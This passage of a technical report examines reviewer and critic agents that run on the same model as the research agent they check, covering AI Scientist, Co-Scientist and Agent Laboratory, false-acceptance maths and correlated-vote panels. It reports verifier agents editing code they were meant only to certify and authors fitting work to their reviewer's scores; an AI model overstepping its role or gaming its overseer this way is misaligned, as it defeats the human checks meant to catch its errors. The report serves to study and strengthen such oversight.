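# Reviewer and critic agents that run on the same model as the research agent

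## What a same-model reviewer is and what it is expected to do

Systems built on large language models now carry out whole research projects, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and drafting papers. Many of these systems use a separate agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task through instructions and tools, to criticise or score the work. Often that critic runs on the same model that did the work. This is easy to set up, since it takes little more than a second prompt, but it is unclear whether a model will recognise its own mistakes when it reviews the work.

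In this report, an agent's base model is the trained language model it runs on, whatever role its prompt gives it. Elsewhere, the term often means a model that has not yet had its final training. The research agent, or author, proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes the paper. The reviewer agent, or critic, judges that work. A same-model reviewer shares the author's base model, while a cross-family reviewer runs on a model from a different developer or lineage.

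*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of a model reviewing its own research. OpenAI's GPT-4o started from a small code template for diffusion models, a kind of generative model, and produced 51 ideas and 16 finished papers. Further sessions of GPT-4o then reviewed the papers. They received the raw text of each PDF and the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and returned strengths, weaknesses, numerical scores and a decision. The 16 papers averaged 3.70 and the best got 5, whereas papers accepted at NeurIPS average about 6 from human reviewers. The low scores show that the reviewer did not approve every paper automatically, but not whether it found the papers' actual faults.

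### What separates the reviewer from the author

An author and a reviewer can differ in their prompts, their context, the tools and files they can access, and their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

The prompt gives the model its role as a reviewer. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, the prompt describes the model as "an AI researcher who is reviewing a paper" and includes instructions to score soundness, presentation and contribution. Such instructions affect what the model writes, but the only knowledge they add is the guidelines they contain.

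Context is the text a model can read when it answers, including any earlier conversation. A reviewer in a fresh context starts a new session without the author's conversation history. The critic in *AutoResearch* (2026) works this way. It receives the hypothesis, the research plan, the evaluation criteria and the artifacts (the code, logs, configuration and result files behind a paper), but not the reasoning that led the author to its conclusions. The designers hope a critic that has to rebuild the argument from these materials will be less inclined to follow the author's earlier decisions.

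A reviewer's access is what it can open, run or alter. The GPT-4o referee saw only the text of a PDF. One paper from that system stated that its experiments ran on V100 graphics cards when they had run on H100s, and no reviewer could have established that error from the PDF alone. Running code may also help because once all reviewers have the output of a real run, their remaining errors should be closer to independent. *DIANOIA* (2026), a framework for multi-agent reasoning, builds this assumption into its mathematics, but acknowledges that reviewers on one base model may still misread ambiguous output in the same way.

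Weights hold the model's knowledge and its blind spots, and in a same-model reviewer they are identical to the author's.

"Role separation" always changes an agent's prompt and sometimes its context and access, but the weights stay the same unless the builder picks another model. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that many benchmarks assign roles by prompt to a single model, which leaves that model free to plan, edit and certify the same solution. The paper compared teams whose roles existed only in the prompt with teams whose roles ran in separate containers with separate message histories. Both kinds of team solved nearly the same share of tasks, but the verifier tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the separated ones. A builder who needs a reviewer that only reviews has to enforce that role with permissions, because a prompt only requests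 it.

Other papers define reviewer independence differently. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adds two dimensions to context and model, one temporal (the reviewer has no memory of earlier rounds) and one structural (the reviewer is not subordinate to the authoring agent). Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adopt two requirements from standards for critical software. The authoring agent's control loop must not launch, configure or terminate the reviewer, and the reviewer must gain nothing from passing the work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) asks which kinds of independence reduce shared failures, and proposes that a different model should not count as independent if it does not lower the correlation of errors when other factors are held constant.

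Most experiments change several factors at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested seven coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Forcing an agent to recheck its own work before finishing raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design. Adding a separate critic that had a fresh context and could run its own checks raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points. The larger gain can't be attributed to the fresh context alone, because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models.

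### Why the same model might catch its own errors, and why it might not

The case for same-model review rests on the expectation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, one can check whether a proposed assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula with hundreds of variables by reading through the formula once, but finding such an assignment may require searching an enormous space. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that any checker can serve as a generator if one proposes candidates and tests each in turn, so the difference between the two is how much computation the search takes. Whether search can always be avoided is the open P versus NP question. The argument for review, however, assumes an exact checker. If the checker only estimates quality, selecting by its estimates raises the expected quality of the output but does not guarantee the quality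 of any one item.

Judging an answer can sometimes be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that this can happen when a question has many correct answers, much as tracing the exact edge of a large dartboard is harder than hitting it. The same is true of some research tasks. There are many acceptable ways to write up an experiment, and deciding whether a borderline claim goes beyond its evidence can be harder than writing a safe one.

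The opposing expectation is that a model that lacks the knowledge to avoid an error will also lack it when reviewing. Sion and April describe how this happens in software. An agent interprets a specification, then derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests are both wrong but agree with each other. A second agent avoids this only if it does not inherit the misreading, and if it has the same weights, it may misread the specification in the same way on its own.

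Whether a same-model reviewer catches an error depends partly on the kind of error. In the paper that Lu and colleagues examine most closely, the generated text reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure. The same text correctly presented a fall from 0.989 to 0.862 as a success, so the model could evidently use the measure properly, and the error was more likely a slip or favourable spin. A second session with the same model has a fair chance of catching that kind of error, but it would probably have missed one caused by misunderstanding the measure.

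Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested both expectations on factual knowledge in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could recognise it. Recognition came first in every model family. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more, it could recognise the fact but not yet state it, and with enough it could usually do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 went through the same three stages on real data, learning stock prices most readily, then basketball scores, then lottery numbers. Each expectation is therefore right about different facts. A second session can help in the middle stage, where the model recognises facts it cannot reliably state, but not in the lowest stage.

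Two details make the result less reassuring for same-model reviewers. The experimenters supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas a same-model reviewer faces errors that were likely enough under its own weights to be generated. And when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. A reviewer in that state will approve outdated claims even though it would not write them itself.

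### From self-refinement to models that check while they solve

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple form of same-model review, in which one model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, most of it in tasks such as dialogue and rewriting, where people or another model judged which version was better. In mathematics the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, which indicates that the model was failing to find errors rather than failing to fix them.

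*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work further, among three roles: an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model turns the score into written advice for the next try. The evaluator often did not rely on a model's judgement. For question answering, it compared the actor's answer with the correct one. In a text-based household game, a hand-written rule flagged agents that repeated themselves or took more than 30 actions, and the system completed 130 of 134 tasks with that rule.

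In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, their term for a model revising its answer with no feedback but its own. They asked why a model that could correct an answer had not given the right one at first. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% initially, 91.5% after one round of self-review and 89.0% after two. It had reached 97.5% when the answer key determined when to stop. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, so review sometimes led them to abandon right answers. Because the models reread their own answers without tools or new evidence, these results are weaker evidence about a critic that starts in a fresh context and can read the logs.

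Later models check themselves while solving a problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), reconsiders its own text, often at phrases like "wait" or "alternatively". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found such phrases in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, against 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models also gained almost nothing from checking their own answers in a separate round, perhaps because they had already got the benefit in the first pass. However, the phrases are weak evidence of real checking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found them in DeepSeek's model before the reinforcement learning, and found that after it, answers containing them were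 not necessarily more accurate.

The 2023 conclusion that models cannot correct their own answers no longer holds for every task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models. On logical formulas, having the models review their own answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the strongest model they tested, Gemini Pro, improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Gains were larger when the model could easily check an answer against stated constraints. Some parts of a research paper can be checked this way, such as whether a number in the abstract matches the results, but much of it is closer to the expert questions.

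### Counting a reviewer's errors

Suppose a research agent produces 100 results, of which 60 are correct, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each. The figures are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong results | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All results | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that the reviewer accepts, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Of the 74 accepted results, 54 (73%) are correct, compared with 60% before review. This difference of 13 percentage points is the verifier gain, a measure Lu and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study of verifiers. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the author kept trying until the reviewer accepted a result.

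Write p for the share of all work that is correct, f for the false acceptance rate, r for the false rejection rate and a for the share of work accepted. Then

gain = p(1 − p)(1 − f − r) / a

The gain is positive only when the reviewer is more likely to accept correct work than wrong work. Strictness alone does not help. A reviewer that rejects half of all work at random has a lower false acceptance rate than one that accepts everything, but both have a gain of zero.

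An f of 50% is plausible. In TeamBench, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. The 49% falls to 22% if missing verdicts count as failures to approve. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as code reviewers. Lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of wrong implementations, strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of correct ones, and 1 − f − r did not exceed 0.15 for any model.

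None of these rates isolates the effect of shared weights. Isolating it requires the own-error excess, which is how much more often a model passes its own wrong work than other models' wrong work. If the reviewer in the table passed 35% of other models' wrong results, its own-error excess would be 15 percentage points.

Reviewers also change their minds, sometimes for bad reasons. Capitulation means withdrawing a sound objection or raising a score when the author disagrees without offering new evidence. Conformity means adopting other agents' view because they hold it.

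A reviewer inside the system that produced the work gives an internal score, whereas an external evaluation comes from people, tests or replications outside that system. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) cites a system called ARIS that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. Because that score is internal, the increase could reflect a better paper or one better fitted to its reviewer. External checks are rare in the research loop. Of the 24 working research systems classified in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), only one had an externally validated check in its loop, and it was a materials-science system older than language-model agents.

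## How research systems build the reviewer role

A reviewer's mistake does little harm if the system only logs the verdict, but a lot if the verdict determines which experiment the rest of the paper builds on. The AI Scientist, Google's Co-Scientist and Agent Laboratory all use language models as reviewers, but they differ in which model does the reviewing, what it sees and how the system uses its verdict.

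### The AI Scientist

The template-based version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, starts from working code that a person supplies. The later template-free version writes its own starting code and searches through many experiments.

In the template-based version, the model that produces an idea is also the first to judge it. In a single response, it proposes the idea and rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, under a prompt that includes the instruction to be "cautious and realistic". Lu and colleagues follow this with a novelty check. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, reads the abstracts of the top ten results, and can repeat this for up to ten rounds before it decides whether the idea is novel. The system discards ideas that overlap too much with published work. But the model also chooses the queries, so a relevant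 paper that its searches miss cannot count against the idea.

The template-free version described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* organises its experiments as a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. OpenAI's o3 generates the ideas, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and code for each node. Several other roles do the judging.

| Reviewing role | Model | Receives | Returns | What the verdict decides |
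|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code critic | o3 | The script, after it has run | Written comments | Nothing directly; the comments stay in the node's record |
| Figure critic | GPT-4o | The plots | Problems such as missing legends or misleading axes | Any problem marks the node as "buggy" |
| Branch selector | GPT-4o | Metrics, training behaviour and plots of working nodes | A choice of node | Which experiment the system extends next |
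| Stage judge | A language model | The end points of the tree | One winner | Where the next stage starts |
| Paper reviewers | o4-mini | The finished PDF | Five reviews with scores and decisions | The material for the area chair |
| Area chair | o4-mini | The five reviews | One merged review and a final decision | The paper's reported quality |

A node also counts as buggy if its code crashes. At each step the system either tries to repair a buggy node or extends a working one, choosing between them with a preset probability. The code critic cannot reject a node, so code that runs without errors and produces readable plots counts as working even if it implements something other than the proposed idea. This may matter in practice, because the paper lists incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

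GPT-4o judges the plots twice, first as the figure critic and then as the branch selector. If it misses a misleading axis the first time, it may well miss it again, so the second judgement is a weak check on the first.

The stage judge has the most influence over the final paper. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, the judge picks one node to carry forward, and the system abandons the other branches. To move from tuning to the main experiments, the code must also beat a baseline on a set of metrics. A language model also chose those metrics, right after the idea stage.

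The review of the finished paper changed less between the versions. In 2024, GPT-4o wrote each review using one example review and five rounds of reflection on its draft. Another session, acting as area chair (the person who makes the decision at a conference), merged five such reviews. Lu and colleagues then set the acceptance threshold at 6. The template-free version keeps the five reviews and the area chair but runs them on o4-mini. Merging five reviews reduces the random variation between one model's answers but does not correct mistakes that all five make.

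The reviews can also influence later research. In the 2024 design, the model receives an archive of earlier ideas when it proposes a new one, and that archive can include the review scores of finished papers. In the later paper, the scores are mainly used to compare versions of the system. Average scores rose with newer author models and with more computing time per paper. When the team submitted three papers to a conference workshop, people rather than the reviewer chose them, based on fit with the topic, correct code and proper formatting.

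The 2024 papers that GPT-4o wrote and reviewed are a clear case of same-model review. The template-free version fits that description only partly. When o3 or GPT-4o criticises the output of Claude's code, the reviewer comes from a different model family. When o4-mini reviews a paper that o1 or another OpenAI model wrote from an o3 idea, the models differ but come from one developer and may share training data and methods. The builders chose models by cost and by performance in small pilot runs, so any independence between author and reviewer is a side effect.

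### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses and experiment plans, mostly in biomedicine, while people do the laboratory work. All of its agents run on Gemini 2.0, so the reviewers use the same model as the agent whose hypotheses they review. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal. A Reflection agent then reviews them individually, a Ranking agent compares them in pairs, and a Meta-review agent looks for patterns across all the reviews.

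The Reflection agent can carry out six kinds of review. An initial review uses no tools and discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed, unoriginal or unsafe. A full review searches the literature and checks the hypothesis against the articles it finds. Deep verification breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, judges each one separately and out of context, then checks whether any false ones are essential to the hypothesis. An observation review looks for published results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do. A simulation review steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment to find where it could fail. A recurrent review repeats the full review, taking into account problems found in earlier reviews and comparisons. Only the full and observation reviews depend directly on published articles. The simulation review depends on the model's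 own understanding of the science, which the Generation agent shares.

In one published example, the system proposed the compound KIRA6 for acute myeloid leukaemia and predicted that it would selectively stop the growth of MOLM-13, a leukaemia cell line. The review listed seven assumptions and rated six of them plausible, two of those with reservations. It rated the compound's safety as unknown, suggested testing other cell lines, and recommended going ahead. In the laboratory, the prediction about MOLM-13 failed: halving cell viability took 1,750 nanomolar, compared with 180 in a non-leukaemia control. The suggestion to test other lines was more useful than the ratings, because KIRA6 worked best on a different leukaemia line, KG-1a, where 10 nanomolar halved viability.

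Search made a large difference to judgements of novelty. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent research ideas from 200 recent biology papers. Because these ideas were already in print, a good reviewer should have rated them as not novel. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The initial review works without search, so it probably lets many known ideas through to the full review, which uses extra computing time but does no lasting harm. Search also raised the ideas' correctness scores from 7.4 to 8.46. This is weaker evidence of better judgement, because the agent could have found the papers the ideas came from.

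Judging correctness was harder. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct idea gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Full reviews by a newer Gemini model reached 0.629 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only 0.521 on ideas from the biology papers. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem with ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes when it evaluated its own work.

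### How the tournament turns comparisons into ratings

The Ranking agent receives two hypotheses with their written reviews and decides which is better. It does not use the Reflection agent's scores directly, and one of its prompts tells the model to ignore any numbers in the reviews because scores from separate reviews may not be comparable. The model makes a single comparison for lower-ranked hypotheses, but for top-ranked ones it writes a debate among imaginary experts, usually three to five turns long, and then names a winner. Because one model writes every side, the debate adds reasoning without adding an independent opinion.

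With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 matches in both orders and found that the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. The debate prompt was also more accurate than the simple prompt when both hypotheses already had high ratings, but on matches drawn from the whole pool, the model did about equally well with either.

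The results of these matches feed into Elo ratings, a system designed for chess players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200, and each match moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points for a surprising result. In the standard chess formula, a player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

and after the match

new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

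where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one match can move a rating. The example here assumes K = 32.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets an established one rated 1400. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24, so it is expected to win 24% of such matches. If the model prefers the new hypothesis, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) = 24 points and rises to 1224, while its rival falls to 1376. If the model prefers the established hypothesis, the new one loses only 32 × 0.24 = 8 points and falls to 1192, while its rival rises to 1408.

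Over many matches, the ratings settle where the predicted win rate equals the actual one. If the model picks one hypothesis over another in 76% of matches, the gap between their ratings settles at about 200 points, whether the model picks that hypothesis because it is right or because it is better written. Further matches tend to correct one-off mistakes but cannot correct consistent ones. The winner gains as many points as the loser gives up, so the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the pool is. A high rating therefore means that Gemini picks a hypothesis over its rivals, not that the hypothesis is likely to be true. Higher-rated answers were more often correct on GPQA, but its questions have known answers, unlike open research questions.

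The ratings determine which hypotheses the system develops further and which ones people see. An Evolution agent takes the top-ranked hypotheses and combines, simplifies or extends them. The new versions enter the tournament alongside the unchanged originals, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis. In the leukaemia work, oncologists received only the 30 top-ranked drug candidates, so they would have missed a good one ranked lower. They chose five for laboratory testing, and three of those inhibited the cancer cells.

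The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that recur across reviews and debates and adds the summary to every agent's prompt. In an example from Gottweis and colleagues, if 90% of reviews of drugs for a brain disease mention that the drug may not cross the blood–brain barrier, the summary should make the remaining reviews check for this too. With this guidance, the AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.597 on the biology papers, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA. Because the summary gives the author and the reviewers the same list of concerns, they may all miss a problem that isn't on it. The Generation agent uses the summary selectively, to avoid writing hypotheses that merely satisfy past criticism.

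### Agent Laboratory

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a person's research idea and produces code and a report. Its agents have job titles such as PhD student, postdoc and machine-learning engineer. The experiments compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, as the pipeline's backend. The paper presents the scorers and reviewers as parts of that pipeline, so they appear to run on the same model as the research agents.

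The first scorer judges code. It receives the research plan, the program and its output, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the work follows the plan. The system keeps a small collection of the highest-scoring programs, picks one at random, has the engineer agent change it, and keeps the new version if it scores well enough. Programs that do not compile get three repair attempts and no score. Because the score doesn't measure the quality of the plan itself, a faithful implementation of a badly designed experiment can score 1. AIDE, an earlier system for machine-learning competitions, avoided this problem because it could score programs by their measured accuracy, but open-ended research often has no such measure.

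The second scorer, adapted from the AI Scientist's paper reviewer, judges drafts of the report, and its scores guide the editing. Once the draft is complete, three reviewer agents assess it for originality, quality, clarity and significance. The PhD agent reads their scores and decides whether to finish or to return to planning, experiments or interpretation.

This last step leaves the decision with the author, the PhD agent, so a low score sends the paper back only if that agent agrees. The arrangement therefore fails Song's structural test for independence. The reviewers also see a draft that the system has already edited to score well on similar criteria, so their approval is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for a draft that had not been edited this way.

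An example review of a paper that o1-mini produced gives it 7 out of 10 and recommends acceptance. The weaknesses it lists include a "lack of in-depth discussion on limitations" and the use of a single dataset. These comments could apply to many papers, and none identifies a specific number, figure or line of code that might be wrong. An author agent could respond by adding a paragraph on limitations, and perhaps raise its score, without checking any results.

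Agent Laboratory also has a co-pilot mode, where a person reviews the work after every stage and either approves it or sends it back with notes. The reviewer agents do not have that authority.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Reviewers in these systems decide whether work moves forward, rank alternatives, suggest revisions and produce the quality scores that developers publish. In other systems, reviewers' scores can also serve as training rewards. The consequences of a reviewing error depend on how the review is used.

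A gate stops work or lets it through. When it passes wrong work, a later check may still catch the mistake. When it rejects correct work, the loss usually goes unnoticed because nobody examines discarded ideas. In the invented example from the previous section, a builder who looked only at accepted work would never learn of the 6 correct results that the reviewer rejected. The harm from a false rejection depends on whether the work can come back. A node that the AI Scientist's figure critic wrongly marks as buggy may lose one round to repairs, but a hypothesis that Co-Scientist's initial review discards is gone. Builders can measure the loss by having a person check a sample of the rejections.

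General leniency matters less when a judge ranks candidates. If the judge gives every experiment two points too many, the order stays the same. Errors that differ between candidates are more dangerous, because picking the top score favors overrated work. Suppose ten experiments are equally good and the judge's scores vary around their true quality with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will then be about 1.5 points too high on average. This does no harm when the experiments are equally good, but a flawed experiment can win the same way. In the AI Scientist, everything after the stage judge's choice would then rest on that flawed experiment.

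When a reviewer guides revisions, its comments matter more than its score. A missed fault stays in the work, and a mistaken objection can lead the author to change something that was right. Co-Scientist limits the damage by keeping the original alongside each revision, and Agent Laboratory similarly keeps a collection of programs. Co-Scientist's Meta-review agent is riskier because one mistaken criticism in its summary can reach every agent. Repeated revision, as in ARIS, also adds a problem because the author may learn what the reviewer likes.

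None of these three systems uses its reviewer's verdicts to train a model. Agent Laboratory calls its code scorer a reward model, but the scores are used only to select programs. A false acceptance can do the most lasting damage when verdicts serve as training rewards. A consistent error would then change the author's weights, making the author more likely in every later project to produce the kind of wrong work that the reviewer accepts.

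Even if a published quality score changes nothing inside the system, it affects what other people believe and which version the developers build next. The AI Scientist's comparison of author models would remain valid if its reviewer, o4-mini, were equally generous to all of them, but would mislead if o4-mini favoured the writing of other OpenAI models. Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, against 3.8 from human readers, so anyone who relied on the automated score would have been misled. Readers often can't check such scores. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

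## Calculating what a second reader adds when errors are shared

How much a reviewer improves the accepted work depends on how accurate the research agent is and how many of its mistakes the reviewer misses. A builder can estimate both from a sample of finished work before paying for a reviewer.

### From false acceptances to verifier gain

Verifier gain is the reviewer's precision (the share of accepted work that is correct) minus the research agent's accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the research agent produces 100 results, 30 of them wrong, and the reviewer passes 90% of the correct ones.

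| False acceptance rate | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63 | 9 | 87.5% | 17.5 points |
| 80% | 63 | 24 | 72.4% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 63 | 27 | 70.0% | 0 points |

At a false acceptance rate of 80%, the reviewer removes 6 wrong results and 7 correct ones. At 90%, it does no better than rejecting results at random.

A reviewer's average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose it passes 80% of the wrong results from its own base model but 30% of those from nine other models. In a test with equal amounts of work from all ten, its false acceptance rate averages 35%, and it judges 82.5% of the results correctly. A builder who relied on those averages would expect a gain of about 16 points, but would get only 2.4 points if the author ran on the reviewer's own model. The builder needs the false acceptance rate for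 the errors this author makes. In a study of verifiers, Lu and colleagues found that models that solved problems better were also more accurate verifiers overall, yet passed a larger share of their own wrong answers.

The possible gain also shrinks as the research agent improves. If 95 of the 100 results are correct, a reviewer with a 30% false acceptance rate adds 3.3 points and one with an 80% rate adds 0.5, while both still reject a tenth of the correct work.

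A small sample leaves the reviewer's false acceptance rate very uncertain. If the reviewer passes 9 of 30 wrong results, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, which puts the gain between about 11 and 23 points. Testing the reviewer on more correct results does not narrow that range, so a builder needs many known mistakes by the research agent.

These calculations describe a system that discards rejected work. Many systems ask the author to try again instead, and the benefit can then be smaller. Suppose an author always solves 70 of 100 problems and always fails the other 30. If it keeps trying until the reviewer accepts something, the reviewer eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 30, and accuracy stays at 70% even with the better reviewer. Retrying helps when the author sometimes finds the right answer. That seems to be common on benchmarks. Lu and colleagues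 tried 144 pairings of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. But a research agent that misunderstands its own measure will probably do so again on the next attempt, so it makes sense to cap the retries and send repeated rejections to a person.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Some builders try to make up for a weak reviewer by running it several times, as the AI Scientist does with its five reviews. Averaging n scores with independent errors divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance falls by a smaller factor, which is the effective number of independent votes:

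effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the reviewers' errors, not the false rejection rate it stood for earlier. Five reviews with r = 0.6 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of such reviews would be worth less than 1.7 votes.

| Correlation r | 3 reviews | 5 reviews | 9 reviews | Upper limit |
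|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

To measure r for pass/fail verdicts, a builder gives all reviewers the same items, marks each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and averages the correlations over all pairs of reviewers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact reduction in variance only if the reviewers' errors have equal variances. That assumption is reasonable for five runs of one model with one prompt, but less so for a mix of strong and weak models. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every item, such as general leniency, which averaging does not remove.

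For repeated runs of one model, r can be very high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. They calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, because a competent judge accepts correct responses more often, and that alone would make the verdicts look correlated. On a balanced set of items, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the same formula, five verdicts with the benchmark's standard prompt would be equivalent to between 1.10 and 1.66. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most ran without extended reasoning, so the range may not apply to a frontier model writing full reviews. Still, 1.5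 independent votes is a more realistic guess than five for a panel like the AI Scientist's.

Different models tend to share fewer errors, though still many. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels, the correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The usual argument for larger panels comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the panel grows. Independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one voter is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

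If reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1%. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is still right only 70% of the time. For an intermediate case, suppose the reviewers all share one verdict on 60% of items and vote independently on the rest, so r is 0.6. A majority of five is then right 75.5% of the time, and even a very large panel can't exceed 82%.

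Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine models from seven families fell short of independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, while its best member scored 71.8% alone. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. The nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time.

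Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty or ambiguity accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth fewer than three votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

A builder can also require every reviewer to accept a result before it passes. Take three reviewers like the better one in the first example, each with a false acceptance rate f of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If they share a verdict on a fraction r of items and judge the rest independently, the share of wrong work that gets past all n reviewers is

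r × f + (1 − r) × fⁿ

*DIANOIA* derives an error floor of the same form for its own reviewers. With r = 0.6, three reviewers pass 19% of wrong results, and adding more can't bring that below 18%.

| Gate | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 63 | 9 | 87.5% |
| Three reviewers, independent errors | 51.0 | 0.8 | 98.4% |
| Three reviewers, r = 0.6 | 58.2 | 5.7 | 91.0% |

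The two extra reviewers add 3.5 points of precision instead of 10.9, and they reject about 5 more correct results. In *DIANOIA*'s experiments on short programming problems, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

### Programs written separately that failed together

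Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Its expected reliability depended on separately written programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

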